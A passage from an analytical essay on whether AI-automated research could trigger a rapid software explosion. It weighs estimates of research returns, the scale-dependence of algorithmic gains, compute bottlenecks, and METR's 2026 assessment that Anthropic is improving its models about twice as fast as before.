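| 3× (their assumption) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10× (Ho's guess) | 2.1 | 7% |

With Ho's guess, 9% is already enough, but with the small-run estimate it falls far short. The first two rows cover only the main training run, while Ho's guess includes data and later training, so the rows don't all estimate the same quantity. Still, they show that uncertainty about what happens at fixed compute is large enough to reverse the conclusion.

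The other inputs are also uncertain. The value of 6.5 for c comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of compute. It applies to algorithms only if a better algorithm has the same effect as more compute, and Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails if progress depends on scale. Research effort may also now be growing much faster than 3× a year. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort has grown faster than the formula assumes without a matching rise in progress, the returns are lower.

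Ho concludes that these corrections make an explosion less likely. One could still happen if AIs doing research found many scale-invariant improvements, or methods that look unimpressive in small runs but do very well in current large ones. Ho thinks both are probably difficult to find, since human researchers would otherwise have found more of them, and gives about a 15% chance that efficiency improves 100,000-fold in a year after automation.

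If better data is the main source of progress, compute could be less of a bottleneck. AI systems might build and check practice tasks for reinforcement learning without larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues see this as more promising than filtering web pages, which they expect to give a one-time gain. But models would still need compute to practise on those tasks.

METR's experiments with the NanoGPT speedrun, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, give some direct evidence of what AI agents can do as researchers with a fixed training target. The agents found their first improvements cheaply but had almost stopped progressing after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contestants kept finding improvements at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% of speed. This is evidence against an explosion in AI progress with the agents of mid-2026, though not with much better ones, and we can't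 infer from a small contest what agents would find in runs of 10²⁷ FLOP.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

The best recent evidence comes from inside Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR staff worked there from August to October 2026, with access to results from unreleased models. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the finding that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

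METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with a lot of uncertainty. It saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

This counts against the simplest scale-dependent account, in which developers keep scaling up a fixed set of old inventions. When budgets grow at a steady rate, an innovation like method Y produces steady progress rather than a sudden doubling in speed.

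Anthropic's training compute was still growing, so the finding does not show that progress could continue without more compute. It also does not rule out new scale-dependent methods. On the index that Ho, Denain and colleagues built, the leading models gained 0.69 units a year after April 2024, about 0.25 from growing compute and about 0.44 from better algorithms and data. If the pace doubled to 1.38 with the same growth in compute, there would be at least two possible explanations. Algorithms and data might now contribute 1.13, or new methods might have doubled the benefit of each increase in compute, so that compute contributes 0.50 and everything else 0.88. Both would give the same scores today, but if compute stopped growing, progress would slow by twice as much in the second case.

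The same problem affects an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that reasoning models improved about two to three times as fast as other models on three measures, but found no acceleration on a fourth. The post *METR Time Horizons* argues that this progress took almost no extra compute, since total compute had not grown faster than before, and that capabilities must therefore depend less on compute than people thought. But compute was still growing 3–4× a year, and reasoning training may have worked only in models that were already large.

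More research compute is another possible cause of Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers work faster has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. In the model Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, and doubling both makes it twice as fast. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once research compute is included. In this model, as in Whitfill and colleagues', a shortage of chips could slow algorithmic progress even if every innovation were scale-invariant.

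The size of the acceleration is uncertain too. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and was 1.4 when it included models from all developers.

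Anthropic could test whether its recent gains depend on scale by training models with its October 2025 methods and its October 2026 methods, comparing them at several amounts of compute, including small ones. If the newer methods had the same advantage at every amount, research could probably keep producing gains after compute stopped growing. The company may already have much of the necessary evidence, since Zvi lists historical data on algorithmic efficiency among the material that METR could see. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster.
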